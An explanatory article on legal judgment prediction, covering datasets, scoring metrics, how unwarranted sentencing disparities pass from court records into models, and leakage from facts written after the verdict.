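# Legal judgment prediction and the disparities in past court outcomes

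## What legal judgment prediction is, and how past disparities enter it

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's decision from a text that describes the case. The decision may be a verdict, a charge, the article of law that applies, a sentence or a ruling on bail. Researchers train a model to reproduce the court's recorded decision, called the label, from the description, called the case facts. They then score the model on how often, or how closely, its predictions match the labels. Most work in the field treats the labels as correct answers, or ground truth, although courts can decide cases wrongly.

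Lawyers might use such a model to estimate a client's chances, and courts with long backlogs might use it to sort cases. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) suggested that human rights organizations could use predictions to find out whether court decisions correlate with biases. But a model that faithfully reproduces past decisions also reproduces the unjustifiable differences in treatment they contain, and doing so does not lower its score.

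### From case facts to a sentence

In September 2021, in the Chinese province of Hunan, a man surnamed Deng defrauded a buyer of 50,000 yuan by offering to sell timber he did not own. Police arrested him in December. He confessed, later compensated the victim and obtained the victim's forgiveness. From these facts alone, a legal judgment prediction model should return article 266 of the Criminal Law, the charge of fraud, and a prison term of three years.

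*Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain why the prison term is the hardest part to predict. Article 266 allows up to three years for fraud involving a "large" amount and three to ten years for a "huge" one. The threshold for "huge" varies by province, and under a notice from Hunan's high court, 50,000 yuan counts as "huge". The judge therefore started from the three-to-ten-year range and, after considering the confession and the forgiveness, imposed three years. A model can predict the article and the charge from what Deng did, but to predict the term it also needs the provincial threshold and an estimate of how much a judge will reduce the sentence. PLJP, an earlier system that looks up similar past cases, cited the right article but missed the threshold and recommended one to two years.

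Outside Chinese criminal law, the prediction usually has a simpler form. A model for an appeal court predicts whether the appeal succeeds. A model for the European Court of Human Rights predicts whether a state violated the human rights convention and, in a harder version of the task, which articles it violated.

Legal judgment prediction tries to predict what a court will decide, whereas risk assessment, which some American courts consult on bail and sentencing, scores defendants by how likely they are to offend again. A risk score can be checked against later arrests or convictions, though police and courts produce those records too. *NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) lists a Hindi collection of 340,280 cases for bail prediction, where predictions are scored against the judge's decision on bail and not against whether the accused later turned up for trial.

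### From formulas to search agents

Legal judgment prediction is much older than today's language models. In *Predicting Supreme Court Decisions Mathematically*, Kort (1957) used decided right-to-counsel cases to derive numerical values for the facts that had influenced the US Supreme Court, then used those values to predict the remaining cases. Nagel (1965), in *Predicting Court Cases Quantitatively*, illustrated similar methods with 149 civil liberties cases from 1956 through 1960. According to McBride, in *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, Mackaay and Robillard were applying machine learning to the problem by 1974, and others tried neural networks on construction disputes in the 1990s. McBride dates the sustained growth of research to 2015 and attributes it partly to better access to digitized data, but found very few commercial products that predict judgments.

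In 2016 Aletras and colleagues used a support vector machine classifier to predict the outcomes of 584 European Court of Human Rights cases from words and short phrases in their text. The court had found a violation in half of the cases, and the classifier got 79% right. *The Judge Variable* (2025) reports later criticism that the sample was small, the work was hard to reproduce, and similar methods scored consistently lower on larger datasets.

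Neural networks, which learn their own features, came next, but they had trouble with long texts. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, reads at most 512 word pieces, while the Strasbourg case descriptions average about 2,400 words. When Chalkidis and colleagues cut the text to fit, BERT did worse than a coin toss. They then had it read each fact separately and combined the results, and this version beat every other model they tried at telling violations from non-violations.

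Many systems from 2025 and 2026 are large language models that retrieve information before they answer. In *GLARE*, Yang, Deng and Dou (2025) had a model list charges that resemble its first guess, retrieve past cases with worked reasoning, and search for legal rules it lacked. They left out sentencing because they considered it too subjective for current models. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) included sentencing and focused on the search queries. In their example, a defendant borrows a phone and runs off with it. Whether this is theft or fraud depends on what the victim intended in handing over the phone, so a query about that intent is more useful than one about the elements of fraud. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding well-built queries and answers that matched the court's.

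### The datasets

All of these text-based systems depend on large collections of published judgments. The largest in the table below is *CAIL2018* (Xiao, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), built from criminal judgments that China's Supreme People's Court puts online. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) covers Switzerland's highest court, and *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (Xie, Steffek and colleagues, 2024) covers the UK Employment Tribunal. India has several corpora, of which the table lists ILDC, as described in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario* (2024), and the much larger NyayaAnumana.

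| Dataset | Courts | Cases | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIL2018 (Xiao and colleagues) | Chinese criminal courts | 2,676,075 | Facts | Law article (183), charge (202), prison term |
| ECHR (Chalkidis and colleagues) | European Court of Human Rights | About 11,500 | Facts | Violation or none; which of 66 articles; importance of the case |
| Swiss-Judgment-Prediction (Niklaus and colleagues) | Swiss Federal Supreme Court | 85,268 | Facts, in German, French or Italian | Approval or dismissal |
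| ILDC (*Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*) | Supreme Court of India | 34,816 | Part of the judgment | Appeal accepted or rejected |
| NyayaAnumana (*NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama*) | Indian courts and tribunals at all levels | 702,945 | Case proceedings | Accepted or rejected; a second version adds "partly accepted" |
| CLC-UKET (Xie and colleagues) | UK Employment Tribunal | 14,582 | Facts and claims | Claimant wins, partly wins, loses, or other |

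The facts in these datasets come from documents that judges wrote once they knew the result, so the wording may give the outcome away.

Each dataset also leaves out some cases. Xiao and colleagues started from 5.7 million documents, kept only judgments with a single defendant, and dropped charges and articles with fewer than 30 cases. Niklaus and colleagues went from about 141,600 judgments to 85,268 by removing appeals that the court had turned away on formal grounds or had both approved and dismissed in part. They counted partial approvals as approvals. Xie and colleagues began with 52,339 tribunal cases and discarded the one-page decisions, many of which record a claimant's withdrawal or an employer's failure to respond. If one group of claimants withdraws more often than another because its members lack money or a lawyer, a model built on the remaining cases will not reflect that difference.

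### Scores, and what they measure

Outcomes are rarely spread evenly. In the Swiss data, more than three quarters of appeals fail. In CAIL2018, the ten most common charges cover 79% of cases and the ten rarest cover 0.12%. With data this uneven, a model can have high accuracy (the share of its answers that match the label) even if it has learned almost nothing.

Take 100 appeals, of which the court dismissed 80 and allowed 20. A model that always answers "dismissed" has an accuracy of 80%. Macro-F1 exposes it. For each outcome one works out precision (of the times the model gave this answer, how often it was right) and recall (of the cases that really ended this way, how many the model found), and combines them:

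F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each outcome. If 80 of 100 appeals are dismissed, a model that always predicts dismissal has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 1 for dismissals, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Its F1 for successful appeals is 0 because it never predicts one, so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A model that predicts that 20 appeals will succeed, and is right about 10 of them, has the same 80% accuracy. But its F1 is 0.875 for dismissals and 0.50 for successful appeals, so its macro-F1 is 0.69.

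High accuracy can accompany low recall at full scale too. A neural network that Xiao and colleagues tried in 2018 got 97.6% of charges right, but its recall, averaged over the charges, was only 21.4%. Macro-F1 gives rare outcomes the same weight as common ones, but it doesn't correct for small groups of people, so a model with a high macro-F1 can still make more mistakes about women than about men.

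A predicted prison term should get some credit for being close to the actual one. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the predicted and recorded terms. If the court gave 6, 12 and 36 months and the model predicts 8, 12 and 30, the errors are 2, 0 and 6, and the mean is about 2.7 months. A model that always gives the same answer can also score well on this measure. Chalkidis and colleagues had models rate the importance of each Strasbourg case on the court's own four-point scale. Always giving the most common rating produced the lowest error, 0.369 points compared with 0.437 for the best neural model, although a constant answer cannot distinguish a landmark case from a routine one.

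The table shows Yang and colleagues' 2026 results on CAIL2018, in percent, alongside those of BERT used as an ordinary classifier on the same test cases.

| Task | LegalEvolver, accuracy | LegalEvolver, macro-F1 | BERT, accuracy | BERT, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law article | 82.1 | 70.7 | 80.6 | 68.3 |
| Charge | 79.4 | 71.9 | 76.4 | 68.7 |
| Prison term | 22.1 | 21.0 | 19.2 | 9.8 |

An agent with access to four legal databases is 1.5 to 3 points more accurate than a type of classifier from 2018. The clearest improvement is in macro-F1 for prison terms, which more than doubles, but the agent still predicts only about one term in five correctly.

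These figures depend on the test as much as on the model. The 1,000 test cases are drawn evenly from all charges, so rare offenses make up a far larger share than they do in court. *Overview of CAIL2018* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition whose final test used 35,922 newly published cases without such balancing, and one leading entry reached a macro-F1 of 0.84 for charges. Chen and colleagues got 46.2% of prison terms right on a random sample of CAIL2018, but they sorted terms into ten brackets and left out cases with several charges. Model size matters as well. LegalEvolver runs on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, while GLARE, on a model four times as large, got 89.7% of charges right on its own balanced sample, so 79.4% is not an upper limit. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) reports a high F1 of 81.5 for Indian appeals, but its system reads the court's own ruling before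 it gives an answer.

People also make mistakes when predicting court outcomes. Xie and colleagues asked two doctoral students in employment law to predict 1,371 tribunal outcomes from the same extracted facts and claims that the models received. The students averaged an F-score of 0.67, compared with 0.56 for the best model, and agreed with each other only moderately. Some of the errors occur because the extracts can omit a fact that decided the case, such as a missed deadline.

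Judges have the most discretion over prison terms, which makes the terms harder to predict. Because of that discretion, this is also the part of a judgment where two people with the same facts can most easily be treated differently.

### How a disparity in the record reaches the model

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as sex, race, religion or age that should not change the outcome unless the law makes it relevant, as it does with age for juveniles. A proxy is a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute, such as a name, a district or a court. A disparity is a difference in outcomes between groups, and it is unwarranted if legally relevant differences between their cases do not explain it. Suppose the men in a set of theft cases got longer terms than the women. The disparity may be warranted if the men stole larger sums, but if the sums, methods and criminal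 records were the same, something other than these factors must explain it.

It is sometimes hard to separate legal reasons for a sentence from other influences. Deng's province was a legal reason for his sentence, because the threshold for a huge amount varies by province. In another case, a place name may only hint at the defendant's ethnicity. Deng also received leniency for compensating his victim, which a poorer man could not have done. Compensation is a legal reason for leniency, so the resulting difference is warranted in the sense used here, even though it reflects wealth.

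Suppose, then, that courts sentenced two groups of equal size, A and B, on the same facts, and that A received 12 months on average and B 15. A developer trains a model to minimize squared error, the square of the distance between the predicted and the recorded term, averaged over all cases. If the model predicts *p* months for everyone in a group, its average squared error for that group is

(variance of the group's sentences) + (the group's average − *p*)²

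The model cannot change the variance, and the second part is zero only when *p* equals the group's average. A model that can tell the groups apart therefore predicts 12 months for A and 15 for B, and no other pair of predictions scores as well.

Removing the gap from the predictions increases the measured error. Predicting 13.5 months for everyone, halfway between group A's average of 12 and group B's average of 15, adds 2.25 (1.5²) to the mean squared error in both groups. Predicting 12 for everyone adds nothing for A and 9 for B, an average of 4.5 if the groups are the same size. The test cases come from the same courts as the training cases and contain the same gap, so a developer who picks the model with the lowest test error picks the one that reproduces the gap.

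Deleting the group from the input doesn't fully solve the problem. If nothing in the text distinguishes A from B, the best single prediction for both groups is 13.5 months, which is six weeks too long for everyone if the proper term was 12 months. Usually, though, something in the text does distinguish them. Suppose a district name appears in 80% of B's cases and 20% of A's, and has no other connection with the sentence. Cases with the name then average 14.4 months and cases without it 12.6. A model that learns those two figures predicts an average of 14.0 months for B and 13.0 for A. This single unreliable proxy preserves roughly a third of the original gap, and a full case description may contain many such proxies.

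A model that predicts a category instead of a number can widen the gap between groups. Suppose that, on the same facts, courts sent 55% of defendants in group B to prison and 45% of those in group A. A classifier that maximizes accuracy and can tell the groups apart will predict the more common outcome for each group, which is prison for everyone in B and for no one in A. The gap grows from 10 percentage points in the court record to 100 in the predictions.

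How much a correction lowers a model's measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. The 2018 competition gave full marks for a prison term whenever the logarithms of the predicted and recorded terms, each with one month added, differed by no more than 0.2. If every defendant in A got exactly 12 months and every defendant in B exactly 15, a model could predict 14 for all of them and still get full marks, but its mean absolute error would rise from zero to 1.5 months. Closing the gap wouldn't raise the model's score, though, because predicting 12 and 15 also earns full marks.

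Language models that search and reason also take in past outcomes through their training rewards and the judgments they retrieve. In Chen and colleagues' system, four fifths of the training reward depends on whether the predicted sentence falls in the same bracket as the court's. The model can also search 10.7 million past criminal judgments for precedents. If courts were harsher on one group, the precedents it finds for a member of that group may be harsher too. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement for LegalEvolver that predictions can inherit social biases from the case data, the retrieval collections and the language model itself. Their accuracy and macro-F1 scores could not show these biases, since both measure agreement with the courts.

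## Choosing inputs that existed before the judgment

A lawyer advising a client can use only what exists before the court decides. Most legal judgment prediction models instead use the facts section of the published judgment, which the judge wrote after reaching a decision. If that section contains information that became available only because the court had decided the case, the input has leakage, and the model's score overstates how well it would predict the outcome of an open case.

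### Facts before and after a decision

*Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2024) describes a Chinese lease dispute from 2023. A landlord sued a restaurant for 142,082 yuan in unpaid rent, fees and damages, and said that the restaurant had still not moved out on July 7. The tenant produced a closure application and chat messages to prove that it had left on May 31. Before the trial, a lawyer had evidence for both dates. In the judgment, the court found that the tenant had not left before July 7 and owed rent for June, and it awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan. A model given this finding as input does not have to predict whose evidence the judge will believe.

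Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, explain why such differences are normal. Each side revises its account in response to the other's, and witnesses may say new things at the hearing. The judge then settles the disputed facts and leaves out those that don't matter under the relevant legal rules. Medvedeva and McBride quote an earlier description of judges' factual summaries as "tailored for consistency with the decision". A facts section can therefore reveal the outcome without stating it, and it can also hide a disparity if judges describe similar conduct differently for different groups.

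*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) measured how well the framing of the facts alone predicts who won a case, after a language model had removed the ruling and everything after it from each case narrative. The study scored predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen won case above a randomly chosen lost one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC was 0.66 to 0.72 on findings that judges wrote after trials and 0.54 to 0.57 on complaints that plaintiffs wrote. Trials and early motions to dismiss differ in more than who wrote the facts, and framing always predicted less well than substance. Still, the judges' accounts were not neutral even with every statement of the result deleted.

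### Identifying, categorizing and forecasting

Researchers use the word "prediction" for three tasks, which Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separate:

- **Outcome identification** extracts the result from the full text of a judgment. This is useful for statistics, such as how many eviction cases end with the tenant losing the home.
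- **Outcome-based categorization** sorts decided cases by result, using other parts of the judgment, usually the facts.
- **Outcome forecasting** uses only documents that existed before the court decided.

Nair and Anish's system for Indian appeals reads the court's own ruling, so it is an example of identification. Models trained on CAIL2018 perform categorization. Categorization can help researchers study which facts go with which results, but it has little value for a litigant, who can look up the outcome of any decided case.

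Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers from 2014 to August 2023 that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12, about 7%, used suitable data, and only seven of those worked from text. Three more papers might qualify, but their data is private. Some papers in the review report accuracies of 98% or 99%, while the 12 with suitable data report between 56% and 79%. Among the text-based ones, a model using complaints reached 61%, one using plaintiffs' claims reached 67%, and only one passed 70%.

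Several unsuitable inputs are easy to miss. One system for Strasbourg cases asks its user questions that only a judge can settle, so the user has to supply part of the decision. Another, for construction disputes, uses the value of the claim, which could mean the sum the claimant first asked for or a sum established only during the proceedings. ADELE, a website for Italian and Bulgarian tax cases, accepts claims that users type in, although its developers did not train or test it on such text.

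An input that existed before the judgment can still be a poor choice if it has no legal bearing on the case. The 79% came from a model that added weather and news trends to its data, and the weather is such an input. So is much of what a model can learn from a claimant's nationality or the name of the court.

Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, compare leakage to teaching to the test. They say that most of the reviewed papers predict a verdict from text that contains it. This is an overstatement, since most of these papers use only the facts section, where leakage is harder to see. They also give reasons to expect modest scores from real forecasts: the available documents may omit some context, judges interpret arguments differently, and the law changes. The field had not changed much by July 2025. Medvedeva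 (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, found the same flaw in newer models that explain their predictions, because these models explain outcomes using facts that were unavailable before the decision.

### The Strasbourg comparison

Researchers can test the effect of late information directly using cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When the court takes up certain applications, it sends the government concerned a summary of the applicant's account and questions about it, such as whether cramped prison conditions in one Hungarian case amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment. The court publishes these summaries, often years before it rules, so the same case has both an early and a late description.

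Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, trained models on each kind of description and tested them on the same cases. They used a support vector machine and hierarchical BERT, the version that processes each fact separately. They trained each model on cases from earlier years and tested it on cases from the next. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

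| Test year | Support vector machine, judgment | Support vector machine, early summary | Hierarchical BERT, judgment | Hierarchical BERT, early summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

The fall from 0.92 to 0.64 that Medvedeva and McBride cite is hierarchical BERT's result for 2019, its largest gap. From 2016 to 2018 the gap was 16 to 18 points, and in 2020 it reversed. Medvedeva and colleagues looked for changes in length, vocabulary, countries and court policy in 2020 but found no explanation for the reversal. A drop of 16 to 18 points therefore summarizes this model's results better than a drop of 28.

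Length does not explain the gap. The facts in the judgments were slightly longer, about 2,000 words against 1,800, but when the researchers cut the judgment text to match, the support vector machine still scored 0.83 for 2019 and 0.77 for 2018. Its most influential phrases averaged 2.5 words on judgments and 1.4 on the early summaries, which would fit a model that had learned judges' stock phrases.

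Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the early summaries also lack legitimate information. They give only the applicant's side, since the government has not yet replied. Part of what the judgment adds is the government's evidence, which a court should consider. The 2019 scores fit this account. On early summaries, hierarchical BERT had an F1 of 0.67 for violations and 0.61 for non-violations, while on judgments the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.93 and 0.91.

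The experiment therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from leakage and how much from missing evidence. This matters little to someone who wants a forecast at that stage. They don't have the government's reply either, so the lower score is the relevant one. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, similarly says that users of JURI SAYS, an online forecasting tool trained on these summaries, must allow for the partial account behind each prediction. Even the lower score applies only to applications that have a summary. The court prepares summaries for only about 15% to 20% of applications, and a person still deciding whether to apply has none.

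Where courts keep dated filings, a model can make a new forecast as each document arrives. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) did this with three restrictions. It removed the filing that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after that date. It calculated the win rates of judges and law firms only from cases that had ended before the current one began. It trained on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested on the rest, about 20,000 cases with 140,000 documents. The restriction on win rates is easy to overlook, but without it, a judge's record calculated over the whole dataset would include the case the model is supposed to predict.

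### Cleaning the judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal

Researchers can rarely get the claim and response forms that parties file with the UK Employment Tribunal. In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether they could find and remove the leakage in tribunal judgments. They used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. A judgment may decide several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, and each claim had its own label of win, loss or other.

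The models read a summary of the case facts, about 80 words long, and a short description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", but not the judgment itself. Language models had written both texts, with instructions to leave the outcome out of the summaries. DeepSeek, a language model, labeled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert with access to the full judgments labeled the 1,128 test claims. No case appeared in both sets.

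Two doctoral students in employment law then read the same summaries and descriptions as the models. They predicted each outcome and marked any text that gave it away. At least one student marked such text in 289 test claims (25.6%), despite the instruction to leave outcomes out. All but one of the trained classifiers did better on these claims than on the others. The exception used only single words as input, so it could not detect a phrase such as "judgment for claimant".

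That comparison has a weakness, because leaky claims may be easier for other reasons. Watson and colleagues went further by altering the input of their best simple model, which gives a weight to each of 5,000 three-word phrases. DeepSeek sorted the phrases by whether they plausibly revealed the result and flagged 200 of them, or 4%. They included "claimant failed to" and "sought to amend". The researchers then ran three interventions:

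| Condition | Macro-F1 (0 to 100) |
|---|---|
| All phrases, in training and testing | 62.27 |
| Trained on the 200 flagged phrases alone | 56.07 |
| Trained on all phrases, with the 200 masked at test time | 60.85 |
| Retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.62 |
| Human experts with the same summaries | About 51 |

The 200 phrases alone were enough to beat the human experts. Masking them at test time lowered the full model's score by 1.42 points, so it relied on them. But a model trained without them lost only 0.65 points. Watson and colleagues conclude that judgments are usable if researchers audit them, because models can learn from other useful signals once the leaks are removed.

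This optimism depends on the list of 200 phrases, and the evidence for the list is weak. A law professor and a doctoral candidate independently checked 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73% of them. DeepSeek agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, barely more than random guessing would produce. Watson and colleagues reply that the test needs broad coverage of strong cues more than a perfect list. But the check leaves that coverage in doubt, because a phrase that DeepSeek wrongly cleared stays in the retrained model.

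The list may also contain phrases that aren't leaks. A worker could easily write "unauthorised deduction from", one of the influential flagged phrases, in a claim form, since unlawful deduction from wages is a type of claim. If such claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is a legitimate predictor, and some of the 56.07 points come from legitimate information.

Masking phrases is also a crude way to remove meaning. The words "the claimant failed to establish" contain three overlapping three-word phrases, and removing "claimant failed to" leaves "the claimant failed" and "failed to establish" unless the list contains those too. No list of phrases can undo a judge's choice of which facts to include. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which studies leakage in datasets built from European court registries, acknowledges a similar limit in its masking, which removes label names but leaves structural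 cues in place.

The small drop after retraining may therefore mean that the model found legitimate signals, or that it found leaks nobody flagged. Scoring the retrained model separately on leaky and clean claims would help distinguish the two, since a remaining gap between the scores would suggest remaining leakage. Some claims labeled clean could still contain hints of the outcome, because the written guidelines told the students to mark outcomes that the text explicitly revealed.

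The classifiers could outscore the students without leakage, because they had learned from 32,030 labeled claims how often each kind of claim succeeds.

### Cases the model has already read

Clean case facts may still not be enough with a language model, because many judgments are public and the model may have been trained on the case or commentary on it. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found in early experiments with Strasbourg cases that models memorize them, especially the much-discussed ones. A model's score on famous cases may therefore be a poor guide to how well it predicts ordinary ones.

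A common test for memorization compares a model's performance on cases decided before and after its training data ends. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate it with programming problems, where GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy ones from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. A sudden drop like this is strong evidence of memorization, but the absence of a drop proves less because developers may have added newer material later. *Multi-Legal-Bench* found no sign that models did better on decisions they could have seen, but only two of the models it tested had published cutoffs early enough to make every 2025 decision new to them.

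Another test is to disguise the case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) replaced the case names and citations in 406 multiple-choice legal questions with fictitious ones. The accuracy of one recent model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, fell only from 73.8% to 73.3%. Given only the case's citation, it still got 41.7% right, well above the 17% expected from guessing among six options. So the model had information about some of the cases but did not need it to answer. The test can't show whether a case was in a model's training data, and unusual facts may identify a case even without its name.

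Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, tested a model's recall of court outcomes by asking it to forecast 100 US Supreme Court cases as if the date were between the oral argument and the decision. They split its written reasoning into separate claims, dated them, and estimated how much each claim had moved the forecast. When they only told the model to respect the date, later information accounted for 11.7% of the reasoning behind its forecasts. With a web search limited to earlier dates, the share rose to 32.5%, partly because web pages carry unreliable dates or change after publication.

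Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked knowledge adds little to legal forecasts. They score each forecast as 1 minus the squared error of the predicted probability. The search system scored 0.835, and a version that checked each claim's date and discarded late ones scored 0.818. But that 0.017 difference is a fifth of the search system's advantage over a model that always answers "50%", which scores 0.75. With only 100 cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

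Retrieval systems such as those of Yang and colleagues can look up the answer directly if their collection of past judgments contains the test case or a later appeal in it.

### Predicting the facts from the evidence

Liu and colleagues propose another way to avoid the judge's account. In legal fact prediction, a model reads the plaintiff's claims and a list of the evidence, then predicts which facts the court will find. A second step uses the predicted facts and the evidence to predict the judgment.

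They tested this on 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types. The task was to predict whether the court would support each claim fully, partly or not at all. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over four general-purpose language models.

| Input | All cases | Defendant submitted evidence | Defendant submitted none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 46.7 | 43.6 | 51.6 |
| Evidence and predicted facts | 48.2 | 44.1 | 54.4 |
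| Facts found by the judge | 50.5 | 45.9 | 57.5 |

Predicting the facts closed 38.5% of the gap between using the evidence and using the judge's findings, or 1.4 of 3.7 points. It helped least when the defendant had submitted evidence, which is when predicting the outcome depends most on working out what happened. GPT-4o's score on those cases fell slightly, from 50.9% to 49.4%.

The order of the evidence also affected the predictions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose outright in 1.8% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and in 18.4% when the defendant's did. Plaintiffs actually lost outright in 17.2% of cases. A developer could fix this bias in one system by trying both orders, but the bias shows that changing the input can introduce an extra-legal factor that was not in the court record.

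The dataset also does not test real forecasting, because Liu and colleagues extracted the evidence descriptions from the judgments, where the judge had already summarized the evidence. The method suits documents written before the judgment, but this experiment did not use any.

### Checks to run, in order

1. **Name the user and the moment of prediction.** A claimant before filing, a law firm before a hearing and a judge before a ruling have different documents.
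2. **Date every input.** Remove anything the user would not have at that moment, including sums and findings settled later. Calculate any record of a judge or law firm only from cases that had already ended.
3. **Split the data by time.** Train on earlier cases and test on later ones, and keep all claims and appeals from one dispute on the same side of the split.
4. **Have at least two lawyers mark leakage in the test set.** Ask about hints as well as stated outcomes, report how often the lawyers agree, and score leaky and clean cases separately.
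5. **Remove the suspected leaks and retrain.** Also train a model on the leaks alone. If the retrained model still does better on the leaky cases, look for leaks that the reviewers missed.
6. **Test language models for recall.** Compare cases from before and after the training cutoff, replace names and citations, and block searches from returning the test case or anything later.
7. **Test on documents that really came first.** A small set of claim forms or briefs is more informative than a large set of cleaned judgments. Medvedeva and McBride recommend the most reliable version: collect the documents in pending cases, record the forecasts, and wait for the courts to rule.

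## Deciding what a past judgment can stand for

After choosing the inputs, a developer has to decide what the labels mean. A label is a short entry in the dataset, such as "appeal dismissed" or "36 months". It can stand for what the court did in that case, what courts usually do in such cases, or what the law required.

Suppose a burglary case could go to any of ten judges. Seven would send the defendant to prison and three would suspend the sentence, and the case goes to one of the three. "Suspended" is an accurate record of what the court did but a poor guide to what courts usually do. The record also doesn't show what the law required. The statute may allow both sentences, or it may set a minimum term that the three judges overlooked, and we can't tell which from the number of judges who favor each sentence.

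| Meaning of the label | How to establish it | What a matching prediction shows |
|---|---|---|
| What this court did | The court record | The model forecast this decision |
| What courts usually do | Many comparable cases, or several judges on one file | The model estimated the general practice |
| What the law required | Legal analysis that does not rely on the outcome | The prediction was correct in law |

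A forecast is a statement about what a court will do, so it should be tested against what the court then does. A lawyer who tells a client that the court will wrongly reject her claim has made a good forecast if the court rejects it. Accuracy and macro-F1 measure how well predictions match court decisions in this sense. Calling a prediction legally correct also requires independent reasons to think that the court decided the case correctly.

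A model trained on individual decisions learns to estimate the usual decision. If nothing in the burglary file indicates which judge will hear the case, the most accurate prediction is prison, which matches the judge's decision 70% of the time. In the other 30%, the judge suspends the sentence and the prediction counts as an error, although the two sentences may be equally lawful. If all ten judges overlooked the same minimum term, the model could reach 100% accuracy while being wrong in law every time.

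Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that an earlier study had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while sympathy did not. The defendant's good or bad qualities influenced the human judges at the margins, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* GPT-4o would therefore lose points wherever sympathy had changed a decision if it were scored against the judges, but not if it were scored against precedent.

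A dataset can hold more than one label for each case. For *JusticeAxis* (2026), law professors and practicing lawyers wrote out three judgments per case: the one the court reached, one that applies the matching statute whatever the circumstances, and one that relies on unsupported legal grounds. The benchmark measures which of the three a model's answer is closest to, which shows whether the model errs by reciting the statute or by arguing without legal support. But it treats the court's judgment as the correct answer, so it can't reveal that the court was wrong. The rigid judgment doesn't establish what the law required either. The judge in Deng's case could lawfully consider Deng's confession and the victim's forgiveness, and ignoring them would not have made the sentence more correct.

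### The case for past outcomes

A litigant with a sound claim still loses if the court rejects it, so the court's likely behavior can matter more to her than the right legal answer. In *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity*, Alexander connects this to the shortage of legal help in the United States. She cites a 2017 survey in which 71% of low-income households had a civil legal problem in the previous year, and 86% of those problems received inadequate help or none.

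Clients pay lawyers partly to estimate their chance of winning. A prediction tool that gave cheap, reliable estimates could help some people represent themselves and save lawyers money on cases they would lose. It might also point lawyers to claims they neglect, making such discoveries less dependent on luck. Alexander describes Gregg Shavitz, a Florida personal injury lawyer who discovered by accident that his clients had claims for unpaid wages and turned his firm into one of the country's busiest in that field.

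Outcomes also exist in large numbers, and other people can check them. Asking lawyers for the right answer is slow, and they may disagree, as Watson and colleagues found even on the simpler question of which phrases leak the result. But American court records are less public than this suggests. Alexander cites a comparison of legal research products in which the counts of one Texas judge's opinions on summary judgment motions in patent cases ranged from nine to 32.

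Equality is another argument. *The Ethics of Automating Legal Actors* (Valvoda, Thompson and colleagues, 2024) describes the principle that courts should treat like cases alike as a basic part of the rule of law. In common law countries such as England, the United States and India, a decision also creates a rule for later cases with similar facts, so what a court did becomes part of what the law requires. This is the best reason to let a label that records what a court did also stand for what the law requires.

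But the principle concerns cases that are alike in legally relevant ways. In the earlier example, courts gave group A 12 months and group B 15 on the same facts. A model that predicts 15 months for the next member of B violates the principle, because it treats that person like earlier members of B and unlike members of A who did the same thing.

### Prediction without reasons

Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, object to the whole approach. Behaviorism, the school of psychology associated with B. F. Skinner, explains behavior by stimulus and response, without reference to thought. They argue that a prediction model treats a judge the same way, or as a forecasting program treats a storm over Lake Ontario. With data on 10,000 past storms, such a program may predict the next one's path better than a meteorologist can, without any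 account of how the atmosphere works. But judges give reasons and lawyers try to persuade them, and a system that links words to outcomes leaves out what the words mean.

They mainly criticize the 2016 Strasbourg study by Aletras and colleagues. For cases about private and family life, the study's most predictive group of words included "son", "body", "result" and "russian". They warn that a court using such a model to decide which applications to hear first might put sons before daughters and Russians before Poles.

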